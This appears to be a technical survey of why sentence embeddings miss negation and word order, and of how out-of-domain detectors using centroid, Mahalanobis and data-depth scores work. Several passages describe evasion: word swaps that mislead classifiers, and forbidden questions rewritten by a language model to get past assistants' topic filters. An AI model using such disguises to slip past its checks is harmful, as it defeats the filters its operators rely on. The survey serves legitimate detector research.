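| Words replaced | Quora | PAWS | MRPC |
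|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.928 | 0.897 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.892 | 0.846 |

Some of the decline may reflect real changes in meaning, because a synonym from a database doesn't fit every context. Quora questions with three replaced words still scored well above the 0.56 average for related questions with different meanings. These high scores help an attacker who swaps a few words to mislead a classifier. LASER scored higher than Sentence-BERT throughout, including 0.879 for three replaced words on Quora, but its high scores for synonyms are less informative than they look because it also gave unrelated questions an average of 0.50.

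The antonym test compares two altered versions of a sentence *S*. One is a human-approved paraphrase *P*, and the other, *A*, has a single verb or adjective replaced by its antonym. An encoder passes if *P* is clearly closer to *S*:

cos(*S*, *P*) − cos(*S*, *A*) > ε

Here ε is a minimum margin above zero. In one example, a lawyer "declined to comment last Friday". The antonym version replaces "declined" with "accepted", and the paraphrase reports that both the lawyer and his client have declined to comment on the case. For all five encoders, most of the differences were negative, so the antonym version was usually closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. Doc2Vec did better than the others, especially on PAWS, but Mahajan and colleagues could not explain why.

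The test is harsh because a paraphrase may change many details at once. The paraphrase about the lawyer, for example, leaves out Friday and adds the client. Even if the antonym moves an encoder's vector, the encoder can still fail if the paraphrase's changes together move it further. The result shows how little reversing one word moves the vector compared with a general rewording, but not that the reversal has no effect.

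The jumbling test works the same way, except that the altered sentence is made by randomly swapping one to three pairs of words in the original. For all five encoders, the altered sentence was again usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was. It is debatable how far away a jumbled sentence should be, since readers can often guess what it meant. Either way, the result is a problem for a detector, because a text with very strange word order can have an embedding close to those of ordinary texts.

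Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences built around a set of 1,200 words, along with altered versions of those sentences. They embedded both with Sentence-BERT, SimCSE and five text-generating language models not adapted for embedding. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences. A larger angle means a lower cosine similarity.

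| Encoder | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Jumbled | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.13 | 27.21 | 38.48 | 19.45 | 42.59 |
| SimCSE | 9.39 | 21.00 | 26.75 | 15.03 | 26.16 |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.94 | 16.76 | 22.80 | 51.89 | 26.44 |
| LLaMA 3 | 12.40 | 17.04 | 21.84 | 38.32 | 27.17 |
| Mistral | 11.15 | 14.87 | 19.70 | 27.91 | 25.88 |
| OLMo | 13.78 | 18.66 | 24.50 | 34.68 | 31.16 |
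| OpenELM | 8.58 | 9.88 | 13.01 | 15.53 | 20.05 |

With every encoder, replacing a word with an antonym moves the sentence's embedding further than replacing it with a synonym, and negating the sentence moves it further still, so the embeddings do reflect the reversal of meaning. But a paraphrase with the same meaning lies further from the original than a negated sentence does for every encoder except SimCSE, where the two distances are nearly equal. For Sentence-BERT, the angles correspond to cosines of about 0.78 for negations and 0.74 for paraphrases.

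Sentence-BERT is not very sensitive to changes in word order. It places a jumbled sentence 19 degrees from the original, hardly further than a synonym replacement. Newer models don't all share this weakness, since four of the five language models placed jumbled sentences further from the original than paraphrases.

The same study included groups of sentences that use one word in different senses. Their Sentence-BERT embeddings were 75 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.25. One shared word is therefore not enough to bring the embeddings of two sentences close together if their topics differ. Shared words have a strong effect when they make up most of both sentences, and such sentences usually share a topic too.

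### Negation in newer encoders

Cao tested eight general-purpose encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. In one test, people rated the similarity between the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase of it at 0.96. GTE-base gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the headline, but gave the headline's negation 0.94. The multilingual E5 model scored both at 0.95, and the other seven models all scored the negation higher than the paraphrase.

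A larger comparison grouped sentence pairs from the STS benchmark by human rating and tested whether each sentence was closer to its partner or to its own negation. For roughly equivalent pairs, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases on average. For near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases. That figure was 83.64% for the best encoder, mxbai-embed-large-v1, and 71.45% for all-mpnet-base-v2, the older library model.

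Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a harder test in which the encoder has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms. For example, "The room is not dirty" means roughly the same as "The room is clean", although it shares more words with "The room is dirty". The eight newer encoders averaged 58.64%, while all-mpnet-base-v2 got 31.32%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

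Scores varied widely among encoders built from large language models, and size alone did not guarantee a high score. The 7-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct got 81.78%, but SFR-Embedding-2_R, built on a model of the same size, got only 58.52%.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a long sentence about university grants, which said that more funding "may be available". Adding "not" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available", which barely alters the meaning, gave a lower similarity of 0.96. This is a single example, and the encoder was SONAR, a multilingual model, rather than a version of Sentence-BERT.

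The same paper has a larger test on US federal regulations. A language model rewrote the second sentence of thousands of sentence pairs, either faithfully or so that it contradicted or distorted the original. One detector embedded each pair as a single text and compared it by cosine similarity with the pairs in the regulations. It could leave doubtful cases undecided, but still accepted 25% of the contradictory or distorted pairs it decided on. A method based on the difference between the two sentences' vectors accepted 1.4%. Kersting and colleagues link the first detector's poor result to cosine's insensitivity to negation within a longer text.

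Many encoders therefore still have this weakness, though it is smaller in the better ones. Cao's comparison predates Qwen3-Embedding, so its results may not hold for the strongest current models. High scores on standard benchmarks don't show that the weakness is gone either. *Aligned Machine* (2026) argues that existing similarity datasets do not reveal whether embeddings match human judgements, and therefore presents a public platform that collects people's comparisons of texts.

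### Likely causes

The contrastive loss is one likely reason that a sentence and its negation can have close embeddings. Most other texts in a batch are about something else, so recognising the topic is usually enough to match a text with the one it is paired with. A batch rarely contains the text's own negation, so ignoring "not" barely increases the loss. This is an inference from the form of the loss, not an experimental result.

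Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SNCSE*, identify a related problem, which they call feature suppression, in training without labelled pairs. SimCSE's unsupervised version runs the same sentence through the network twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and treats the two results as a matching pair. Matching pairs therefore always have identical wording, while non-matching pairs share few words, so the encoder can learn to judge whether sentences match in meaning by how many words they share.

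Antonyms raise another difficulty, because they occur in similar contexts. Restaurant reviews describe both good and bad service, so a model that learns words from their surroundings tends to give "good" and "bad" similar vectors. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) offer this explanation in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*. In their tests of six older encoders, sentence pairs with an antonym or a negation always scored higher on average than pairs that experts had judged highly similar. They used only 7 antonym pairs, 13 negated pairs and 11 highly similar pairs, so the result is only suggestive.

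Sentence-BERT had an advantage here because its original training data included contradictions. But many contradictions in inference data differ widely in wording, such as paying for groceries and being asleep at home, so an encoder can learn to separate them without attending to one small word. The 2023 tests also used two later library versions of Sentence-BERT rather than the models from the 2019 paper.

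Pooling token vectors by averaging them may add to the problem. If two 12-token sentences differ in one token and all the other token vectors stay the same, averaging divides the difference by 12. With fixed word vectors such as GloVe's, the average doesn't depend on word order, so a jumbled sentence has a cosine of exactly 1 with the original. In a transformer, attention and position information make each token's vector depend on the other tokens and their order, so Sentence-BERT can distinguish the jumbled sentence from the original. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues used the vector of a single marker token as the embedding, and negated sentences still came out nearly identical to the originals until the training was changed.

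Mahajan and colleagues suspect that a large overlap in words hides single-word changes, citing their earlier set of tests, *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), in support. The 2023 study attributes the problem with jumbled sentences to training tasks that don't require an encoder to represent word order properly. Neither study trained encoders with and without the suspected cause, so both explanations are still conjectures.

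### Training with negated sentences

Wang and colleagues did test a remedy. A program inserted explicit negations into the training sentences, and the loss then required each negated sentence to be somewhat less similar to the original than an exact copy was. If Δ is the cosine with the negated sentence minus the cosine with the copy, the extra loss is

max(Δ + 0.1, 0) + max(−Δ − 0.3, 0)

If the copy has a cosine of 0.99 and the negated sentence has 0.97, Δ is −0.02 and the loss is 0.08, so training pushes the negated sentence away. The loss is zero when the copy's cosine is higher by 0.1 to 0.3. If the difference exceeds 0.3, training pulls the negated sentence back, because it still shares the original's topic.

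On 5,000 test sentences, the most common similarity between a sentence and its negation was about 0.98 without this loss and 0.90 with it, compared with 0.93 for SimCSE. With the loss, the most common similarity between random pairs was 0.37, so a sentence was still far closer to its negation than to an unrelated sentence.

The average score on the seven similarity sets rose from 78.21 to 78.97. When Wang and colleagues treated negated sentences as unrelated texts, the score fell to 74.37. An encoder that pushes negations far from the original sentences separates texts that people rate as similar, so it gets worse at the task most people use embeddings for. The method covers only explicit negation words, not antonyms.

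### What a vector contains and what its distances express

Two sentences can have a high cosine similarity even though their vectors record an important difference between them, if the entries that record it contribute little to the cosine. Suppose an embedding has three entries, and the third reflects whether a sentence is negated. A statement has the vector (4, 4, 1), its negation (4, 4, −1) and a paraphrase (5, 2, 1). The negation's cosine with the statement is 0.94, while the paraphrase's is only 0.92. Multiplying the third entry of every vector by 3 lowers the negation's cosine to 0.56 and raises the paraphrase's to 0.94.

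Real embeddings have hundreds of entries without labels, so Cao estimated their usefulness from examples. Each example had a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation. For each entry *k*, Cao calculated how much it added to the paraphrase's cosine minus the negation's, averaged this over the examples and rescaled it to get *v*ₖ. The weight of the entry is

*w*ₖ = exp(*a* *v*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*a* *v*ᵢ)

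where a larger *a* gives more weight to the entries that distinguish negation. The encoder itself stays unchanged.

Weights learned from only 200 examples raised the eight newer encoders' average score on SemAntoNeg from 59.22% to 73.74%. Even gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct improved, from 81.78% to 87.43%. Much of the information about negation that seemed to be missing must therefore have been in the vectors already. Weights learned from simpler negations in the STS data helped less. They added about 2 points on SemAntoNeg and lowered the encoders' correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1 point. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters.

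BERT without further training gives an even clearer case. Its averaged vectors do worse than GloVe's under cosine similarity. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both on SentEval, a set of seven classification tasks that includes judging sentiment and sorting questions by type. A logistic regression classifier, which learns a weight for every entry of the embedding, reads the vectors and predicts the label. These are the results alongside the cosine scores:

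| Sentence vector | Cosine, average over seven similarity sets | Trained classifier, average accuracy on SentEval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first-token vector | 29.19 | 84.66 |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 54.81 | 84.94 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 61.32 | 81.52 |
| SBERT-NLI-base | 74.89 | 87.41 |

The two columns measure different tasks, so only the rankings within each can be compared. BERT's first-token vector is by far the worst under cosine similarity but beats GloVe as input to a classifier. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, whereas the classifier can weight some more than others. Fine-tuning improved the scores in both columns but raised the cosine score much more, so its main effect was to make the distances reflect useful information.

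This also helps explain the "dilemma" in the title of the 2023 study by Mahajan and colleagues, who found that Sentence-BERT averaged 86.9 on SentEval but failed the antonym and jumbling tests. They suggest that SentEval may be too easy or that cosine may be a poor measure of how sentences relate. The second explanation fits the BERT results well, since SentEval trains a classifier on the vectors while the other tests use raw cosine. A later version of the study (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2024) added GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, which performed about as well on SentEval as the much smaller encoders.

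Another way to examine a vector's contents is to turn it back into text with a decoder, such as the one that comes with SONAR. When Kersting and colleagues encoded a complaint about terrible food and slow service, this decoder returned both criticisms almost word for word. But *SONAR* (2023) warns that a decoder can also restore missing information from language patterns it has learned, so accurate decoding is only partial evidence that the information was in the vector.

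A trained classifier or a set of learned weights can detect a distinction that has too little effect on cosine similarity, but only if the developer has examples of that distinction. A detector trained only on ordinary texts has no such examples. It can measure how much those texts vary in each direction of the embedding space, but this isn't enough to identify which directions separate a harmless request from a harmful one with nearly the same words.

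## Which texts count as out of domain

Whether a text is out of domain depends on the reference set and the task. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) uses a request to send someone $25 through Venmo as an example of out-of-domain text, because its assistant handles things like alarms and weather reports. The same request would be ordinary for a payments chatbot.

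Researchers define "out of domain" in two ways. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, ask whether a text comes from the same distribution as the training texts. Lang and colleagues ask whether its correct label is one of the classifier's *K* known labels. If not, the text belongs to an extra class, *K* + 1. A medical question sent to a bank is out of domain under both definitions. A customer's report of a lost card, written in verse, is out of domain only under the first, because it is unlike the training texts but has a supported label.

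### Content and background

Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into two groups. Semantic features vary with the label, while background features, which usually include genre, style, length and language, have the same distribution under every label. In film reviews sorted by sentiment, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads changes "movie" to "book" but keeps "best", so only the background features change. When a flight-booking bot receives a request for meal vouchers, the semantic features change, because none of the bot's labels fits the request.

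The division depends on the task. If the classifier sorted reviews by product type, "movie" and "book" would be semantic features, and the same move from IMDB to GoodReads would change the content. A general-purpose sentence encoder has no information about the task, so its distances mix the two kinds of change.

The confidence of an ideal classifier reflects only one of them. If *s* stands for a text's semantic features, *b* for its background features and *y* for a label, then by Bayes' rule

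*p*(*y* | *s*, *b*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*b* | *y*) *p*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*y*)

The middle factor drops out because it is the same for every label. If "movie" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, its presence or absence doesn't help the classifier predict sentiment.

Some texts are hard to classify as in or out of domain. For one collection, people edited IMDB reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Arora and colleagues count this as a change of content. Under Lang and colleagues' definition, the edited reviews are in domain, because each still fits one of the original labels, positive or negative.

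### Which changes call for rejection

The system should reject a text if a change of content leaves it without a correct label. A change of background is a reason for rejection only if the classifier stops working. Arora and colleagues measured classifiers' accuracy on familiar and new sources, and tested how well a detector could distinguish the two. The detector was a small language model, GPT-2, further trained on the familiar texts. It gave higher outlier scores to texts whose words were harder for it to predict.

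| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on familiar source | Accuracy on new source | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 0.979 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | 93.8% | 94.4% | 0.987 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2% | 88.9% | 0.989 |
| SNLI (inference) | MultiNLI (inference) | 90.1% | 77.9% | 0.967 |
| SNLI | RTE (inference) | 90.1% | 67.5% | 0.946 |
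| RTE | SNLI | 75.1% | 82.0% | 0.812 |

The detector recognised Yelp reviews almost perfectly, even though the classifier did slightly better on them than on its own test data. The detector did a little worse on RTE, where the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 22 points. A high AUROC therefore shows that the text comes from a different source, but not that the classifier makes more mistakes on it.

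For changes of background, Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to the new source rather than detecting and rejecting the texts. They make an exception for uses such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction does more harm than a refusal. A developer can check which approach fits by labelling a sample of texts from the new source and comparing the labels with the classifier's predictions. If the predictions are accurate, those texts belong in the reference set.

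### How the common tests build their cases

To build CLINC150, Larson and colleagues paid online workers to write both the 22,500 supported queries and the unsupported ones. Some unsupported queries were mistakes by workers trying to write a query for a supported intent. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts turned out to be unsupported, so checking them required detailed knowledge of all 150 intents. Examples of unsupported queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Because the supported and unsupported queries were collected in the same way, they differ little in style, and a detector has to recognise the difference in content.

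CLINC150 covers ten domains, however, and its unsupported queries are mostly far from any one of them. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of these queries and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. The intents they withheld from training provide harder cases. They withheld five of the 15 banking intents, choosing ones similar to those they kept. For example, they removed "freeze account" but kept "account blocked". They also withheld 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77. They trained RoBERTa on ten examples of each remaining BANKING77 intent and flagged queries on which its confidence was low. This method flagged 94% of CLINC150's unsupported queries but 79% of the queries from the withheld BANKING77 intents.

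Researchers often divide out-of-domain cases into far and near. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) defines far cases as different from the training data in both labels and style, and near cases as similar in both. It adds "adjacent" cases, which overlap with the training data as much as possible, such as photographs of the same face with different expressions. A request to freeze an account is nearly adjacent for a system that only explains why accounts are blocked.

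SNIPS has about 15,000 requests to a voice assistant, divided into seven intents such as getting the weather and rating a book. It comes from the developers of a platform for building such assistants, described in Coucke, Saade and colleagues' *Snips Voice Platform* (2018). The dataset contains no unsupported requests, so researchers create them by removing some intents from the training data. In one version, the remaining intents cover at least 75% of the training texts, and results are averages over five random choices of intents. The withheld requests have the same background as the rest, but they fall into a few groups, whereas real users' requests are much more varied.

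Gangal and colleagues built ROSTD to avoid this artificiality. Annotators looked at examples of every supported intent in an existing collection of 43,000 requests, then wrote sensible, grammatical sentences that fitted none of those intents. Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. About 4,590 sentences remained, including "fix a pot of coffee", subjective questions and statements of opinion.

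ROSTD may have its own weakness. Its supported and unsupported sentences were collected separately, so they may also differ in background. In tests by Gangal and colleagues, a detector based on classifier confidence did worse on ROSTD than on SNIPS, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.94. But a plain language model trained on the supported sentences did better on ROSTD, with 0.95 compared with 0.82. A difference in background could explain this pattern, though Gangal and colleagues did not test that explanation.

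### Setting whole datasets against each other

Another common test treats one dataset as in-domain and a different one as out-of-domain. Nobody has to write or check new texts, but the datasets usually differ in many ways. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) reports that the average text has 9.5 words in SST-2, 133 in Yelp and 231 in IMDB. A detector could do well on some of these pairs just by counting words.

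To measure how easy each pair of datasets is to tell apart, Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on word counts alone. Its training data included examples from both datasets, which a real detector would not have. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs of sentiment or inference datasets. When they instead split one news collection by topic, with the five most common topics as in-domain and the rest as out-of-domain, the same method reached only 0.72.

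Baran and colleagues tested detectors on text that differed to varying degrees from the news headlines used to train a classifier. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on headlines about new topics, 0.93 on tweets and more than 0.99 on IMDB reviews. The tweets had topics similar to those of the training headlines but a different style. The detector was therefore better at detecting a change in style than a change in topic, although only the new topics left the classifier without a correct label.

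A detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to language. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes a trained detector of machine-written text that had learned to count line breaks. Standardising the text before training lowered the score on the original benchmark by 0.074 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and raised it on outside data. The same problem can arise in tests that take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections.

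### Hard cases

The film review datasets IMDB and SST-2 can count as out-of-domain for each other because their texts differ in length, or as in-domain because both are used for the same sentiment task. Chiang and Lee (2022) note both options in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* and choose the first, treating every different dataset as out-of-domain. The second makes more sense for a working sentiment classifier. One trained on SST-2 lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on IMDB, so a filter that rejected IMDB reviews would mostly discard reviews that the classifier would label correctly.

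A banking request that the assistant cannot carry out still matches the reference set in topic, style and length. Zhang and colleagues call such a request "in-domain" but "out-of-scope", because they define a domain by its topic. If the domain is instead the list of things the assistant can do, the request is out of domain and the assistant should reject it, but its embedding may lie among those of supported requests.

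If a customer asks for her balance in Hindi, only the language is unusual, so the right response depends on whether the rest of the system handles Hindi. Baran and colleagues count all non-English text as out-of-domain for their classifier, which builds on a model trained on English. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model assistants that should work in several languages, and counts refusing a permitted question in Chinese or Hindi as an error. These assistants follow a written policy rather than a reference set. To enforce such a policy by embedding distance, a developer would need sample texts that represent everything it permits, in every language.

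Rare but legitimate requests are even harder to classify. For example, a bank may support closing a dead relative's account but have only two such messages among its 5,000 reference texts. The request is in-domain because the bank supports the task, but it looks unusual because so few reference texts resemble it. Adding examples helps once the developer knows about the gap, but developers are most likely to overlook rare requests.

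Text that mentions certain social groups can also be rare. Arora and colleagues cite a toxic-comment classifier that did worst on comments mentioning one demographic group, where its accuracy was 34.2% below its average. Flagging such comments for human review could prevent some wrong decisions, but it would also delay more of the ordinary comments that mention that group. Arora and colleagues also warn that someone could use the detector to discriminate on purpose.

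### Choosing what is normal

Most detectors use ordinary human messages as the reference set. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reverse this in *Human Texts Are Outliers* to detect machine-written text. They treat text from language models as normal and human text as outliers, arguing that models write fairly consistently, while people vary too much for any sample to represent them all.

Average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) between embeddings from a version of RoBERTa trained with a contrastive loss support the argument. The "attacked" texts come from a second benchmark, which includes texts altered to evade detection.

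| Texts compared | Clean texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two machine-written texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| One of each | 1.60 | 0.79 |

On the attacked texts, a human text is closer on average to a machine-written text than to another human text. A detector that scored texts by their average distance from a reference set of human text would rate machine-written texts as slightly more normal than human ones. With machine-written text as the reference set, the average distance is 0.19 for machine-written texts and 0.79 for human ones, so the same score separates the two well.

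One version of the detector, DeepSVDD, computes a centre *c* from the embeddings of machine-written texts, then trains the encoder to reduce their average squared distance from *c*. If two such texts have the embeddings (1, 1) and (3, 1) and *c* is their mean, (2, 1), the loss is 1. A human text at (5, 5) has a squared distance of 25 and counts as an outlier. Zeng and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.983 on their main benchmark. They also add a contrastive loss to help separate human from machine-written text, so the result does not come from modelling machine-written text alone.

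Zeng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument against training an ordinary two-class classifier. They prove that such a classifier can come within Δ of the lowest possible loss on its training data, yet exceed the lowest possible loss on real-world text by more than

0.9 *q* (*D* + 1) Δ

Here *q* is the share of human texts, and *D* measures how much the human texts in the training data differ from human text in general. If *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 19, the excess is more than nine times Δ. The theorem shows that a classifier this bad exists, but it doesn't show that normal training would produce one.

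The same message can therefore be normal for one detector and an outlier for another. For example, a bank's filter treats a customer's clumsy complaint as ordinary text, while Zeng and colleagues' detector flags it as an outlier. Both results are correct, because the detectors' designers wanted to find different things.

### Out of domain and adversarial

Being adversarial depends on the author's intent rather than on the reference set, so a text can be out of domain, adversarial, both or neither:

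| | Not meant to mislead the system | Meant to mislead the system |
|---|---|---|
| **In domain** | A customer asks for her balance | A reviewer swaps words in a complaint so that a sentiment classifier labels it positive |
| **Out of domain** | A customer asks a bank whether two medicines are safe together | A user presents the same medical question as a query about a pharmacy payment, to get past the bank's filter |

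Lei and colleagues produced many texts of the last kind by having a language model rewrite forbidden questions to look like ones the assistant should answer, while still asking for the same information. The assistants refused far fewer of the rewritten questions than of the originals. On a two-dimensional map of one example, the centre of the rewritten questions had also moved towards that of the permitted ones. Such maps distort distances, so this is only weak evidence of a shift, but such a shift would help an attacker evade a detector that flags distant texts.

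Chiang and Lee argue that a system should respond differently to adversarial and out-of-domain text. If somebody has swapped words in a review, the system can try to restore the original wording and then classify it. If the text is out of domain because no label fits, restoring the wording won't help, and the system should decline to answer. The system can't choose between these responses using a single outlier score.

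## How distance from ordinary text is measured

Different formulas for measuring distance from ordinary text can rank the same texts differently. Each formula computes an outlier score from a new text's embedding *z* and the embeddings of *n* reference texts. Some measure the distance from *z* to a centre, some compare *z* with the nearest reference embeddings, and others fit a boundary around the whole reference set.

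### Distance from a centre

The simplest score compares *z* with the centroid μ, which is the average of the reference embeddings:

score(*z*) = 1 − cos(*z*, μ)

Measuring a text's distance from the mean of the reference embeddings requires no labels, and the detector stores only one vector. If all the embeddings have length 1, this score ranks texts by their average cosine similarity to the reference texts, and an average can hide a close match. Suppose a tenth of a bank's reference texts are about mortgages. A mortgage question has a similarity of 0.8 to those and 0.2 to the rest, so its average is 0.26. A vague message has a similarity of 0.4 to every reference text, so its average is 0.4. The vague message therefore gets the lower outlier score, although no reference text resembles it closely.

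The centroid score also ignores how widely the reference texts spread. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

*D*(*z*) = √( (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ) )

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the coordinates vary independently, multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance.

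Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

| Embedding | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(9/4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(2.25/0.25) = 3 |

The point (3, 0) is farther away in a straight line, but ordinary texts vary a lot in that direction. If they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 32% of them have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 or more, and only about 1% have a distance of 3 or more.

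When the reference texts have labels, a detector can use one mean per class. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, give the usual score as the squared distance to the closest class mean:

*S*(*z*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

To estimate the shared covariance, a program subtracts each reference text's class mean from its embedding and pools the differences from all classes. This assumes that embeddings spread the same way in every class. If requests to block a card are nearly identical while complaints vary widely, distances computed with the shared matrix will be too small for the card requests and too large for the complaints.

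The vectors' lengths can also distort the score. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors for images varied widely between models, and linked this to large variations in vector length, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every vector to length 1 reduced the problem. Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, so that variation common to every class counts for less. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that this variant helped most with image models not fine-tuned on the in-domain classes.

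### Estimating the covariance

For embeddings with 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 295,296 free entries, made up of 768 variances and 294,528 covariances between pairs. With 500 reference texts, the differences from the mean can cover at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 269 or more, so the matrix has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. Any set of fewer than 768 texts has this problem. Each estimated mean adds one text to the minimum, so a bank with 77 intents and one mean for each needs at least 845 texts.

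An invertible covariance matrix can still be a poor estimate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 1,000 texts would range from about 0.015 to 3.5, according to random matrix theory. In the direction with the smallest estimate, the detector would exaggerate distances about eightfold. With 5,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 1.9.

Shrinkage pulls the estimated variances towards their average. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses a common form:

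Σ = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / *d*) *I*

Σ̂ is the raw estimate, *d* is the number of dimensions, and tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances, so tr Σ̂ / *d* is their average. *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The raw estimate is unchanged at α = 0, while at α = 1 every direction has the same variance, so the score ranks texts by Euclidean distance from the mean. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the reference data. Barkley and colleagues use a simpler correction, adding a small constant to every variance.

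In the two-number example, the average variance is 2.125. With α = 0.2, the variances become 3.625 and 0.625, and the Mahalanobis distances become 1.58 for (3, 0) and 1.90 for (0, 1.5). Above α = 0.32, (3, 0) becomes the more distant point. Shrinkage prevents division by tiny, unreliable variances, but too much erases real differences in spread.

Dimension reduction instead cuts the number of entries in the covariance matrix. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the reference texts vary most, and the detector keeps only those. With 64 directions, the matrix has 2,080 free entries. But the discarded directions may be the ones in which an unusual text differs from the reference texts. If a detector in the example kept only the first direction, the point (0, 1.5) would have a distance of 0.

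When unusual texts differ from ordinary ones in a direction where ordinary texts vary widely, the difference adds little to the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by that large variance. Balachandran notes that shrinkage can only partly correct this. A few extreme reference texts can also inflate the estimated variances, and robust estimators limit this effect by giving those texts less weight.

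### When ordinary text forms several clusters

A single mean can fail even when the covariance estimate is perfect. Suppose half the reference texts cluster around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), and each cluster has a variance of 1 in each direction. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are hardly any texts, and the overall variance along the first coordinate is 26. A new text at (0, 0) gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, while a text at the centre of either cluster gets 0.98. With one mean per cluster, the new text gets a distance of 5 and each cluster centre gets 0.

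In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) projected the encoder vectors of a French translation model onto two dimensions, using German or Spanish sentences as the out-of-domain text. The vectors for ordinary and out-of-domain sentences formed several separate clusters, which a single mean could not represent. Principal component analysis projects points without bending the space, so gaps on such a map are also gaps in the full space.

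A classifier's developer can fit one mean per label, but a translation model has no comparable labels. It outputs tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary about a hundred times larger than a typical list of labels. A clustering algorithm could supply groups, though the developer would have to choose how many. Darrin and colleagues instead average the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens for each input, then compare this average with the closest such average from the reference set.

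Data-depth scores replace the covariance matrix with ranks. The depth of a point says how central it is in a set of points, much as a median is central in a list of numbers. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, project the embeddings onto *m* random directions and compute

depth(*z*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ min(*F*ⱼ, 1 − *F*ⱼ)

The depth of a text's embedding *z* is the average, across directions, of the smaller of *F*ⱼ and 1 − *F*ⱼ, where *F*ⱼ is the share of reference texts that lie at or below *z* along direction *j*. For example, if three of ten reference texts lie at or below *z* in one direction and one does in another, the smaller values are 0.3 and 0.1, and the depth is 0.2. Low depth indicates an outlier, so a detector flags texts whose depth is below a threshold.

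This depth score assumes no Gaussian shape and requires no matrix inversion, so it works with fewer than 768 reference texts. Extreme reference texts have little effect because only their rank matters. Colombo and colleagues point out that its computing time grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the time to invert a covariance matrix grows with the cube of that number. Depth can still require more computation. With 1,000 directions, 5,000 texts and 768 dimensions, calculating it directly takes about 3.8 billion multiplications for each new text, while inverting the matrix takes roughly half a billion and happens only once. Storing the sorted projections of the reference texts removes most of the repeated work.

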